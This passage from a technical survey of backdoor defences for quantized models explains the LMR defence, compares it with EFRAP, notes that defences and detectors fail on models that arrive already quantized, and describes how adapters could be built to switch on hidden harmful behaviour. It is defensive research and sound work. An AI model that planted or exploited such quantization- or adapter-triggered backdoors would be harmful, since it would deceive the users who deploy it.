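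LMR first has to guess the target class. It trains a copy of the model to do badly on a few clean pictures until its accuracy is close to chance. This suppresses ordinary classification but leaves most of the backdoor in place, so the damaged model tends to favour the target class. LMR then picks the class with the highest average log-probability. Yang reports that this method identified the right class in every test.

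It then returns to the original model and fine-tunes it with a loss that includes this term for every clean picture from another class:

max(0, z_c − z_best + m)

Here z_c is the logit of the suspected target class, z_best is the highest logit among the other classes, and m is the required margin, usually 3. If the model sees a picture of a dog and outputs a logit of 8 for "dog" and 6 for the suspected class, the loss is 6 − 8 + 3 = 1. The loss falls to zero once "dog" leads by 3. Two other terms keep the other classes accurate. LMR then removes the final-layer features whose links to the suspected class changed most, and trains briefly on clean pictures to restore accuracy on that class.

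A larger margin gave better protection. In a test on BadNets, the attack success rate was 92.70% after ordinary fine-tuning, 69.57% with a margin of 1, and 4.84% with a margin of 10. Adding the remaining loss term lowered it to 0.69%.

Yang compared LMR with EFRAP on ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10 (clean accuracy followed by ASR, in per cent):

| Type of backdoor | No defence | EFRAP | LMR |
|---|---|---|---|
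| Ordinary, average of nine | 95.55 / 96.80 | 95.51 / 89.41 | 95.03 / 0.53 |
| Quantization-conditioned | 91.62 / 99.73 | 91.46 / 0.60 | 91.15 / 0.47 |
| Quantization-conditioned, trained on a clean model's outputs | 93.74 / 99.58 | 93.78 / 0.61 | 91.86 / 0.14 |
| Activated by pruning | 81.74 / 99.99 | 90.17 / 99.38 | 84.08 / 1.54 |

EFRAP worked very well against the two backdoors that depend on quantization but had almost no effect on the one activated by pruning. LMR worked against all three, but it lowered the quantized models' accuracy by up to 1.9 points.

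LMR needs labelled pictures, and its selection rule always flags something as suspect, so it would also alter a clean model. Like EFRAP, it trains only on clean inputs, and a wide margin on those doesn't guarantee a wide margin on triggered inputs. It also assumes that the backdoor has a target class, so it can't be used directly against attacks that make a language model inject text or write insecure code.

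### Models that arrive already quantized

Many people download a model that someone else has already quantized. If they don't have the original weights, they can't tell how far rounding moved each weight, or in which direction.

Error-guided methods fail when the user has only the quantized model. The user can convert the stored integers back to ordinary numbers, but every weight still sits exactly on a grid value. Quantizing the weights again on the same grid produces no truncation error, so EFRAP's flip term and QVec's shift δ are both zero, and QVec leaves the model unchanged. ReQOR has no difference between full-precision and quantized outputs to correct.

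Rounding the weights to a different grid would create new rounding errors, but the only model available as a reference would already have an active backdoor. The defender would have to detect or remove the backdoor in the quantized model, as with an ordinary backdoor.

Detection may not work either. *Quantization Blindspots* covers five detectors, and only Neural Cleanse found the BadNets backdoors at full precision. None found them after 8-bit quantization. On the full-precision CIFAR-10 model, Neural Cleanse found a patch of size 215.6 for the target class, compared with a median of 282.1. After quantization, it gave a size of 27.9 for every class. The identical values suggest that the search for a patch had stopped working, so this result is better evidence of a problem with running the detector on quantized models than of a well-hidden backdoor.

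The safest option is to get the full-precision version from the publisher and quantize it with a trusted tool. The user can then apply a rounding defence during quantization, although the publisher could still have hidden a quantization-conditioned backdoor in the full-precision version.

Adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that adjust an existing model for a new task, create another gap in the defence. An attacker who knows which quantized model people will combine an adapter with can calculate that model's rounding errors in advance. In principle, the attacker could then design the adapter to behave well with the full-precision model and badly with the quantized one, even though the base model is clean.

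ReQOR's correction has the same form as a common type of adapter, and a correction along a single direction in each layer was enough to switch a backdoor off in nine tests. An adapter of similar size might therefore be able to switch harmful behaviour on.

Users often keep adapters at 16 bits, which leaves no low-bit roundings in the adapter to flip. A defender could change the base model's rounding instead, which might disrupt an adapter that relies on the exact rounding errors. But EFRAP would calculate those roundings from the base model alone, without accounting for how the adapter changes the model's behaviour.
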